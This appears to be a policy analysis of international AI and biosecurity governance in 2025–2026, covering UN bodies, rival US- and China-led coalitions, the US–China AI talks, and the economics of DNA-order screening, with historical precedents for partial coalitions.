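In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue, a meeting for governments and other groups, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

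The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while 117 states voted in favour. China, Russia and most American allies supported the panel, but an American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes American scientists, but their government has less reason to act on the panel's findings.

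Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI. The panel could assess whether chatbots help a novice grow a virus, or whether suppliers can recognise DNA sequences designed by AI, but a government's secret weapons programme would fall outside its mandate. The General Assembly's limit probably made agreement easier, but it left the hardest biological cases to the BWC, which has no scientific body of its own.

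In 2024, the UN looked like a place where the United States and China could agree. The United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, China sponsored one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, and each supported the other's. Neither resolution was binding. American opposition grew stronger under President Trump when the discussion turned to permanent bodies.

### Rival groups led by China and the United States

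#### The organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, signed up to it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The two counts match if China is the remaining signatory.

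The organisation attracts countries that had little influence over the American and European forums. China can offer them training, open models and help with infrastructure, while the UN panel offers mainly advice. Some of the organisation's members have weak oversight of biological research, so it could in principle spread good practice on model testing or DNA screening. But it covers AI in general, and membership alone doesn't commit a government to either.

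Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times claimed that Washington sought AI talks with Beijing because these partnerships made it fear losing the global race. They have an obvious interest in that explanation. Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks in May, two months before the Shanghai signing.

#### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for advanced AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. India joined during the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

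Pax Silica is mainly an economic and security partnership, so its members have not promised to test models for biological risk or screen DNA orders. It could still affect both if the United States made access to chips or data centres conditional on such safeguards. That would give a reluctant government a commercial reason to adopt them, but it would not influence countries that Pax Silica deliberately excludes.

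#### Kazakhstan and the choice between them

The United States plans to tell governments that they cannot belong to both the Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan has joined both, so it will have to leave one or obtain an exception if Washington enforces the rule.

It has good reason to join both, since choosing either side would endanger important business with the other. It borders China and Russia and trades heavily with them, and it has minerals that the United States wants to buy from somewhere other than China.

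Kazakhstan also has unusual experience with biological weapons. It inherited a huge Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk and later dismantled it with American help. In 2020 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety, based on the BWC and accountable to the UN Security Council. Few countries are better placed to carry a biosecurity proposal between the two groups, but an exclusive membership rule would make that harder.

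The American rule may be meant to stop states in both groups from passing on restricted technology or information about supply chains. That concern applies much more to chips than to biosecurity, so a narrower rule could restrict sensitive technology without forcing a country to leave all of the other group's AI safety discussions.

### The US–China talks of 2026

#### From Beijing to Washington

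Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that they had also agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) linked the decision to growing concern in both countries about misuse of increasingly powerful models.

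The United States and China continued to compete on AI after agreeing to talk. In June the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was that China would get ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By July the two sides were reportedly planning a September meeting, which would be their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

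Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. These aims could extend to preventing biological weapons development, but Xi did not mention such weapons in his remarks on AI.

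At the summit, the US and China committed to a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found that the two governments described these results in similar terms, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that name. The Chinese statement kept the term "AI". The difference does not affect the channel, but it suggests that each government wrote its account partly for a domestic audience.

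CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit. Analysts it cites thought the new working groups still mattered because they could stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

#### Whether the incident channel covers biology

The channel's usefulness for biology depends on details the governments have not explained. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked who would be at each end and what would count as an incident. His examples of possible incidents were a stolen model, a computer intrusion and a market crash.

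The definition would matter if, for example, a developer in Shanghai found that people abroad had retrained its open model to give dangerous help with pathogens. A narrow definition might not include this discovery if nobody had built a weapon yet. A broader one would let Chinese officials warn Washington while DNA suppliers could still watch for suspicious orders. The warning would also depend on the company telling its own government, and no US federal law specifically requires American developers to do this.

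The channel might also help if an outbreak led one country to suspect the other of an attack. The Straits Times cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who sees a similar use for the channel in cyberspace, where one government might need to assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. After an outbreak, however, a suspicious government would want more than assurances, including samples and access to the place where the outbreak began.

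Bessent set out the American plans in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to discuss testing models before release and keeping the technology subject to human judgement, and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. VOA points out that he did not say whether the channel was working yet, seven weeks after the leaders had agreed to it.

Bessent also limited expectations, saying "We should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he promised to keep trading with China while reducing American dependence on foreign supplies, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The AI dialogue was one of several new channels he described, along with boards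 for trade and investment.

#### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The Chinese account doesn't mention biology or the incident channel.

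The American account came mostly from spoken remarks. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that Washington had not yet published its own version when the Chinese one appeared. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In September, he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say which guardrails he had in mind.

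The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

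In an earlier agreement, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Either government could more easily deny or reinterpret the Shenzhen understanding. Even a short written sentence on biology would be more useful than a broader promise that only one side describes.

The talks also took place during a dispute over technology. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent saw no contradiction between the talks and the restrictions, saying American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous"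 Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

#### The declaration with Russia

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that day for the first summit of the three leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the four-point text. The leaders promised to reform the UN and plan to increase supplies of refined fuel. They also opposed what they consider abuses of jurisdiction by international courts, and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

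The US, Russian and Chinese governments each published a version of the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (White House, 2026). The versions differ mainly in the order in which they list the countries (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The three leaders therefore left a common written record, which the US–China meeting did not.

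The declaration contains nothing on AI or biology. Its promise to discuss preventing the spread of weapons covers only nuclear ones. It does not mention the BWC, although all three countries are parties and the convention's working group was due to hold its last session less than three weeks later. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times.

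#### No known commitment on biology

The leaders' meetings in May, September and November 2026 produced no known commitment on biology. The Straits Times includes AI-assisted bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, but that description comes from the news agency AFP, not from the agreement. Bessent's September remark that the talks could cover biological weapons came closest, but it was an American official's description of a possible subject, not a promise by both governments.

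Despite the omission, the leaders may have discussed the subject in private. Governments often publish only part of what they say to each other, and their accounts sometimes differ. When the American secretary of state and the Chinese foreign minister spoke on 11 November, the American account covered denuclearisation and a possible meeting with Putin, but the Chinese account mentioned neither, according to VOA. Still, companies couldn't follow a promise on DNA screening or model testing that was never published.

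Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who expects farm trade to be easier to advance than AI or chip controls and thinks early results on farm trade could build trust. Biosecurity is also easier to advance than chip controls, because neither country gains from a terrorist with a pathogen, but unlike farm trade it has no exporters asking for a deal.

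### The reasons governments give

#### The United States

American officials object mainly to international authority over AI. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. Around the same time, he called it "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it".

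Besides warning about the harm regulation could do, Vance told other governments in Paris that partnerships with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Much of the speech concerned technology from countries such as China, so it helps to explain Pax Silica as well as the refusal to sign.

These objections leave room for some agreements. The United States signed in New Delhi, belongs to the network of institutes and negotiated an incident channel with China. It accepts voluntary statements, technical work with allies and direct deals with a rival, but resists permanent bodies that it can't control. A bilateral promise to screen DNA orders would fit that pattern better than a new UN agency.

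American officials also want to protect their country's lead in AI, which can encourage talks as well as prevent them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China, according to The Straits Times. If he is right, the United States could become less willing to talk as Chinese models catch up, even though the shared danger would be greater. Chan also considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

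#### China

China presents itself as a defender of equal access to AI. At Bletchley its vice minister for science, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. When Li Qiang proposed the Shanghai organisation, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That argument appeals to governments that also resent export controls on biological equipment.

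The Seoul statement includes help for developing countries among its aims, so concern for those countries doesn't explain why China refused to sign it. China may have objected to signing a text shaped by a smaller, mostly Western-aligned group, or to how the text dealt with severe risks. Neither reason can be confirmed without an official explanation. China's signature at Bletchley shows that it does not object in principle to naming biotechnology as a risk.

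China has explained its reasoning more clearly on nuclear talks. According to The Korea Times, Beijing has consistently turned down three-way negotiations on cutting nuclear weapons because it says it has far fewer of them than Washington or Moscow. A government that believes it is behind in AI could make the same argument against limits on powerful models. The argument would apply much less to DNA screening, which doesn't hold any country at its current level of technology.

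#### Britain and Russia

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. The United States feared that international rules would go too far. A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Biological misuse is one of the security questions the declaration left out, so a stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign but made the United States even less likely to do so.

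Britain did not invite Russia to the Bletchley summit after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia's absence from the early summits was not always its own choice. Elsewhere, Russia has opposed new forums by arguing that suitable ones already exist. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, and Russian diplomats said such questions belonged in an existing Geneva group on autonomous weapons. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block its decisions.

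## How much does the absence of a major state weaken a framework?

How much the absence of a major state weakens a framework depends on how the efforts of different countries combine. Economists call protection from a pandemic a global public good because it benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, or rely on others' contributions, and there is no world government to make it contribute.

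Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that the supply of some public goods equals either the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). The usual assumption was that supply is the sum of everyone's contributions.

Suppose three countries contribute 9, 8 and 1 units of effort. The sum is 18, the weakest link is 1 and the best shot is 9. If the country contributing 9 stops, the sum halves and the weakest link falls to 0, but the best shot only falls to 8. If the country contributing 1 stops instead, the sum only falls to 17 and the best shot stays at 9, but the weakest link still falls to 0.

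### Which controls need everyone

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. That describes prevention well, but measures that limit the damage after an attack depend less on every country taking part.

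| Control | How efforts combine | What the absence of a major state does |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Close to weakest link | Serious harm if its suppliers sell abroad and don't screen voluntarily |
| Restraint in releasing models | Close to weakest link, among countries able to build advanced models | Serious harm, because one open release reaches everyone |
| Disease surveillance | Mostly a sum | Loses its money and laboratories, and leaves a blind spot if an outbreak starts there |
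| Vaccines and treatments | Best shot | Little harm if another capable country does the research |

Each supplier that screens closes one route, even if others stay open. Screening is therefore what economists call a "weaker-link" good rather than a pure weakest-link good, because the smallest effort matters most but larger ones still help. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on such goods.

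For screening, a country's size matters less than how its suppliers behave. A small country with one careless exporter can do more harm than a large one whose suppliers all screen without a law requiring it. Restraint in releasing models depends on fewer countries, because only a few have frontier developers. But if a Chinese or American developer publishes a dangerous model, restraint in the other country protects very little.

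Hirshleifer expected less free-riding on weakest-link goods than on other public goods, because a country that does less also lowers its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Barrett is more pessimistic about bioterrorism. He expects governments to neglect prevention and spend more on measures such as vaccine stockpiles, because each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of preventing an attack and can't rely on others to prevent one.

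The experiments give some hope for governments that fear the same danger and trust each other to act, but less for a poor country with more urgent diseases to fight or for rivals that suspect each other of cheating.

Contributions to disease surveillance are mostly additive, because each extra laboratory or reporting system increases the chance of noticing an outbreak early. A large donor's departure therefore weakens surveillance roughly in proportion to what that donor paid. The United States, long the biggest funder of the World Health Organization, left it in January 2026. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* warns that states may spend too little on surveillance if they expect others to finance it.

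But money from elsewhere can't replace a report from the country where an outbreak begins. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 secret, which let the disease spread before other countries could prepare. The secrecy broke no international health rule, because the regulations then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments have since strengthened those regulations.

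Vaccine research is the opposite case. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research behind both main polio vaccines, which people around the world now use. A country will pay for such research alone if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. If no country's benefit is that large, several have to share the cost, and each may wait for the others. This is why Hirshleifer expected best-shot goods to be the most neglected. Barrett cites an estimate from 2000 that only 10% of research funds went to the diseases that made up 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people.

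A vaccine formula is much easier to share than doses. In an emergency, a government outside a distribution agreement may keep the vaccines its factories make at home, even if its scientists publish all their findings.

### An illustration with five suppliers

A hypothetical example, not an estimate of the real risk, shows why the remaining gap matters. Suppose 80% of DNA suppliers screen their orders and catch every dangerous one, and a customer tries five suppliers at random. The chance that all five screen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of reaching at least one that doesn't is about 67%. If 95% of suppliers screen, that chance falls to about 23%.

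| Customer's approach | 80% of suppliers screen | 95% of suppliers screen |
|---|---|---|
| Tries five at random, and nobody shares refusals | 67% | 23% |
| Tries at random, but the first refusal ends the attempt | 20% | 5% |
| Knows a supplier that doesn't screen | 100% | 100% |

Sharing refusals helps a great deal at either level of coverage. The customer is less likely to succeed at 80% coverage with sharing than at 95% without it. But a shared list can't by itself stop a supplier that never checks it. Somebody has to act on the warning, for example by questioning the customer, for the first refusal to end the attempt. If the customer lives in a country whose police don't cooperate, the warning may achieve nothing.

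Higher coverage also makes a random search slower. If 95% of suppliers screen, a customer needs 22 tries to have the same chance of finding one that doesn't as five tries would give if 80% screened, and each refusal is another opportunity for someone to notice. But raising coverage from 80% to 95% doesn't hinder a customer who already knows a supplier that doesn't screen, unless that supplier starts screening.

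Even if every supplier screens orders, some risk remains if the software makes mistakes. If each supplier misses one dangerous order in ten, a customer who makes five independent tries has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppliers using the same software would probably miss the same orders, so repeated tries would help the customer less, but an order that got past one supplier could get past them all.

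The calculation also shows why a government's signature is a poor measure of coverage. If a country with a third of the world's suppliers stayed out and none of them screened, a buyer who tried five suppliers at random would find at least one that didn't screen 87% of the time, even with perfect screening everywhere else. If all that country's suppliers screened perfectly by choice, the chance would be zero, even without their government's participation. Large Chinese suppliers already screen, so the damage from China's absence depends mostly on the smaller companies that don't.

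### What stops an individual and what stops a state

RAND (2026) plans for attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Its August strategy layers nine measures in a "defence in depth" because an attacker might get past any one of them. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

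Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes research on what different kinds of attacker could do at each step, from the first idea to a finished weapon. People with few resources may fail because they can't get the information or materials. States and other well-funded groups may get round those limits, so governments have to deter them by making an attack look more costly and less useful.

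#### Limits on information and materials

Access controls mainly hinder individuals, and an absent state weakens these controls by leaving another route open to people everywhere. The effect of its absence therefore depends mainly on whether it supplies foreigners with something they can't get elsewhere.

#### Combining the warning signs

RAND also wants governments and companies to detect misuse by combining signals. Someone might query several AI models, order from several DNA suppliers and buy equipment from several vendors. Each company would see only ambiguous activity, but their combined records may reveal a pattern. RAND concludes that this requires central infrastructure for sharing information, which no single organisation can provide.

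A missing state removes part of that pattern, possibly the decisive part. Suppose an American AI company notices troubling questions and a Chinese supplier refuses an order from the same person. Either event alone may not justify an investigation, but the two together might. Combining the records would raise the same secrecy concerns as comparing split DNA orders across borders. The two governments could start by sharing confirmed refusals of the most dangerous orders, which would reveal less about ordinary customers.

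#### Deterring a government

A country can use the threat of punishment to deter an attacker, whether or not the attacker belongs to an agreement. But it has to know whom to punish, and the CGSR (2026) summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, reports a widespread expectation that attackers would use biological weapons secretly. Timely detection and attribution are therefore central to deterrence. According to the summary, the necessary technologies are largely available but not yet combined into one system.

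An absent state can make attribution harder by refusing to share samples or admit investigators. This may matter even if the state had no part in the attack, because the outbreak could have started on its territory.

Governments can also deter an attack by making it less effective. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes this as a framework for the United States, and RAND counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US expert group, calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. A country can build much of this alone, so this is the part of RAND's approach that another state's absence weakens least.

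Resilience is unlikely to deter someone who wants to cause panic or doesn't care how many people die. It also takes time to build, and it deters an enemy only if they believe it will work. Still, unlike most other deterrents, it helps after a natural outbreak too.

Signing a treaty may change very little for a state with a secret weapons programme unless other states can check its compliance. The Soviet Union ran such a programme while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention.

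### Precedents for acting without everyone

#### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful case of a partial coalition that grew. *Article 4*, its trade rules as published by the UN environment agency (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member could avoid the bans if it submitted data showing that it fully complied with the limits and the members confirmed this.

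The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting substances, had ratified it, so early members knew they wouldn't be acting alone. As more trading partners joined, staying out cost a country more in lost trade than it saved by free-riding. Barrett argues that this changed a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

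Rich members of the Montreal Protocol also paid poorer members' extra costs under amendments agreed in 1990, and their fund had raised $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote. The protocol had 170 members when DeSombre (2000) reviewed it in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. By 2009 every country had ratified it, according to the World Trade Organization.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade bans. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several other advantages: a clear danger of skin cancer, agreement among scientists, reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, and benefits greater than the costs for most countries. An official American analysis cited by Barrett found that a 50% cut would have given the United States benefits 65 times the cost even if no other country had acted. Brack notes that negotiators later disagreed over whether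 the bans were meant mainly to attract members or to stop factories from moving abroad.

Synthetic DNA resembles ozone-destroying chemicals in some ways. Companies sell both as physical products, and an honest customer can easily switch to a safer source, because a gene from a supplier that screens orders works as well as any other. AI models resemble these chemicals much less, because they cross borders without passing through customs.

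The larger difference is that ozone protection depends on the sum of all reductions. If countries responsible for 95% of the chemicals had stopped using them, the world would have gained most of the benefit. But if 95% of DNA suppliers screened their orders, the remaining 5% could still serve every customer the others refused.

Excluding a major state would also hurt the countries that excluded it. Barrett stresses that a trade threat has to be credible and severe enough to change behaviour. An Atlantic tuna commission with about 35 members restricted trade with countries that undermined its fishing limits. This had little effect because a country could sell its catch at home or to other non-members. The United States and China have large domestic markets too, and cutting off either would disrupt laboratories elsewhere.

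#### Rules for ships

Governments first tried to reduce pollution from ships by limiting the oil that tankers could release in certain areas of the sea, but they could not monitor or enforce these limits well. In the 1970s a treaty began requiring separate tanks for oil and ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. Barrett explains that each port that refused substandard tankers gave shipowners another reason to comply. By November 2003 the treaty's members accounted for almost 97% of world shipping tonnage.

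A rule requiring benchtop DNA synthesisers to have built-in screening would follow the same logic. Customs officers could check a machine's certificate much more easily than officials could check everything a laboratory makes. But a synthesiser may never leave the country where it was made, unlike a tanker, which has to enter foreign ports to earn money.

#### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force, which leading economies founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, pressures countries by listing them. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. Banks elsewhere then examined transactions with them more closely, which could make ordinary trade and borrowing slower and more expensive. All 23 had left the list by October 2006, after changing their laws or practices.

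Russia was on the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist until 2002 and joined the task force the following year, so blacklisting can work on a major state that wants access to foreign banks. It has worked much less well on North Korea and Iran, which already do relatively little business with those banks. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but blacklisting such a large economy again would be costly for its trading partners.

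Financial blacklists have power because banks depend on one another to make international payments. DNA suppliers don't depend on one another in this way, so governments, research funders or large customers would have to provide the pressure. An attacker could also use a public list of careless suppliers to choose where to buy. Publishing only the names of suppliers that pass a test would reduce that danger but not remove it, because anyone could look for companies missing from the list.

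#### Technology export clubs

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a group called COCOM. The controls slowed Soviet access to some equipment, but one company's sales could do lasting damage. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied machinery that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers.

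Groups of countries that control exports work best when few companies can make the product. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, so the Dutch government has been able to keep them from Chinese buyers. This has also given China a strong reason to develop its own. Biological AI tools and synthetic DNA have far more suppliers, so a similar group would have less power over them. Its members could still control a few specialised machines or private models that outsiders can't yet copy.

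The Wassenaar Arrangement shows that a major state can weaken a framework from inside. Russia is a member, and the group decides by consensus. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement on new controls much harder, so several other members adopted matching national rules instead. These rules covered fewer countries but did not need Russia's consent. The Australia Group avoids this problem because neither Russia nor China is a member, but it also has no influence over their licensing decisions.

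### Ways to proceed without a major state

#### Starting with willing countries

A small group of governments can test a rule before asking others to accept it. For DNA screening, members could agree on a common test, learn how often it fails, and exchange warnings about refused orders. This would give them some protection from the start, and countries that join later could enter a working system.

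However, such a group needs a way to make joining attractive. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes environmental coalitions whose members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes departure without a world government. The method would not work for DNA screening. A threat to stop screening until China joined would not be credible, because stopping would expose the members to more danger, and China probably wouldn't believe it.

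Early members could offer practical benefits instead, such as free software, help with difficult orders and faster shipping between approved suppliers. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's similar idea for climate policy, in which participants give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't receive. If the benefits are too small, the countries that matter most may stay out.

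#### Making market access depend on compliance

The American policy on DNA orders already gives foreign suppliers a commercial reason to screen. Governments could go further by requiring every imported gene to come from a certified supplier. Such a rule would be harsher than offering benefits to members, and it would risk retaliation if it excluded an important exporter.

The Montreal Protocol's exemption for countries that complied without joining suggests a useful compromise, in which governments would certify individual suppliers instead of countries. A certified Chinese company could keep selling abroad even if Beijing rejected the agreement, and US membership would not stop an American company that failed certification from losing its foreign customers. Suppliers would have to accept test orders and outside checks to be certified, but their governments could still forbid them to cooperate.

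Shepherd argued that trade limits on non-members could help bring the United States into a climate treaty, citing the Montreal Protocol and agreements on endangered species and hazardous waste. The hazardous waste treaty, the Basel Convention, also shows how such limits can fail. The United States signed it in 1990 but never ratified it, and still trades waste with some members under separate agreements that the treaty allows. Similar agreements on DNA trade would need to require the same screening standard, or non-members would have much less reason to comply.

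#### Relying on steps each rival wants to take

Demonstrated cooperation, in which each rival takes steps that already suit it, can begin without an agreement. ChinaTalk argues that repeating such steps can gradually build trust. It also argues that Xi Jinping has a strong motive to support screening, because he doesn't want another pandemic to come out of China.

Vaccines, outbreak detection and domestic DNA screening all suit this approach. Limits on open models suit it less well, because a country that accepts them alone may lose users to its rival. Inspections of military laboratories suit it least, since each side fears that the other will learn its secrets while hiding a programme of its own. The last two measures depend on reciprocity, so each side needs some assurance that the other will act.

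Self-interest may also produce uneven rules. A government could screen orders from its own residents carefully but spend little on checking foreign customers, or not screen for sequences that mainly threaten another country's farms. A state that has cooperated may therefore still leave gaps that matter to other countries.

### Whether partial rules push activity elsewhere

Critics argue that a rule only some states adopt may move dangerous work to the least regulated place. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution, where restrictions raise industries' costs at home, production shifts abroad, and emissions there rise. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports research suggesting that broad international cooperation generally reduced this kind of displacement when countries conserved forests. On this view, governments should wait for wide participation or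 risk losing oversight of the work they wanted to make safer.

The objection is weaker for DNA screening, because honest customers have little reason to change suppliers over a small cost or occasional delay. An attacker may switch, but has to find a supplier that doesn't screen, pay it and get the shipment across a border. Each step could expose the plan. Without a screening rule, the attacker could have ordered from the nearest company.

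The critics have a stronger case when a rule bans an entire line of research or delays every release of a certain kind of model. Scientists and developers then have a reason to move and take their skills and investment with them. Their new government may inspect them less carefully, and the old one may no longer know what they are doing. A country could therefore sometimes reduce the danger more by closely supervising a risky experiment than by banning it while other countries still allow it. This is a poor argument, however, for allowing work whose possible harm far exceeds its benefits.

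Governments can reduce companies' incentive to move abroad by basing rules on where a company sells instead of where it is located, as the EU's AI Act does. A company that moves its headquarters still has to comply unless it also gives up its European customers.
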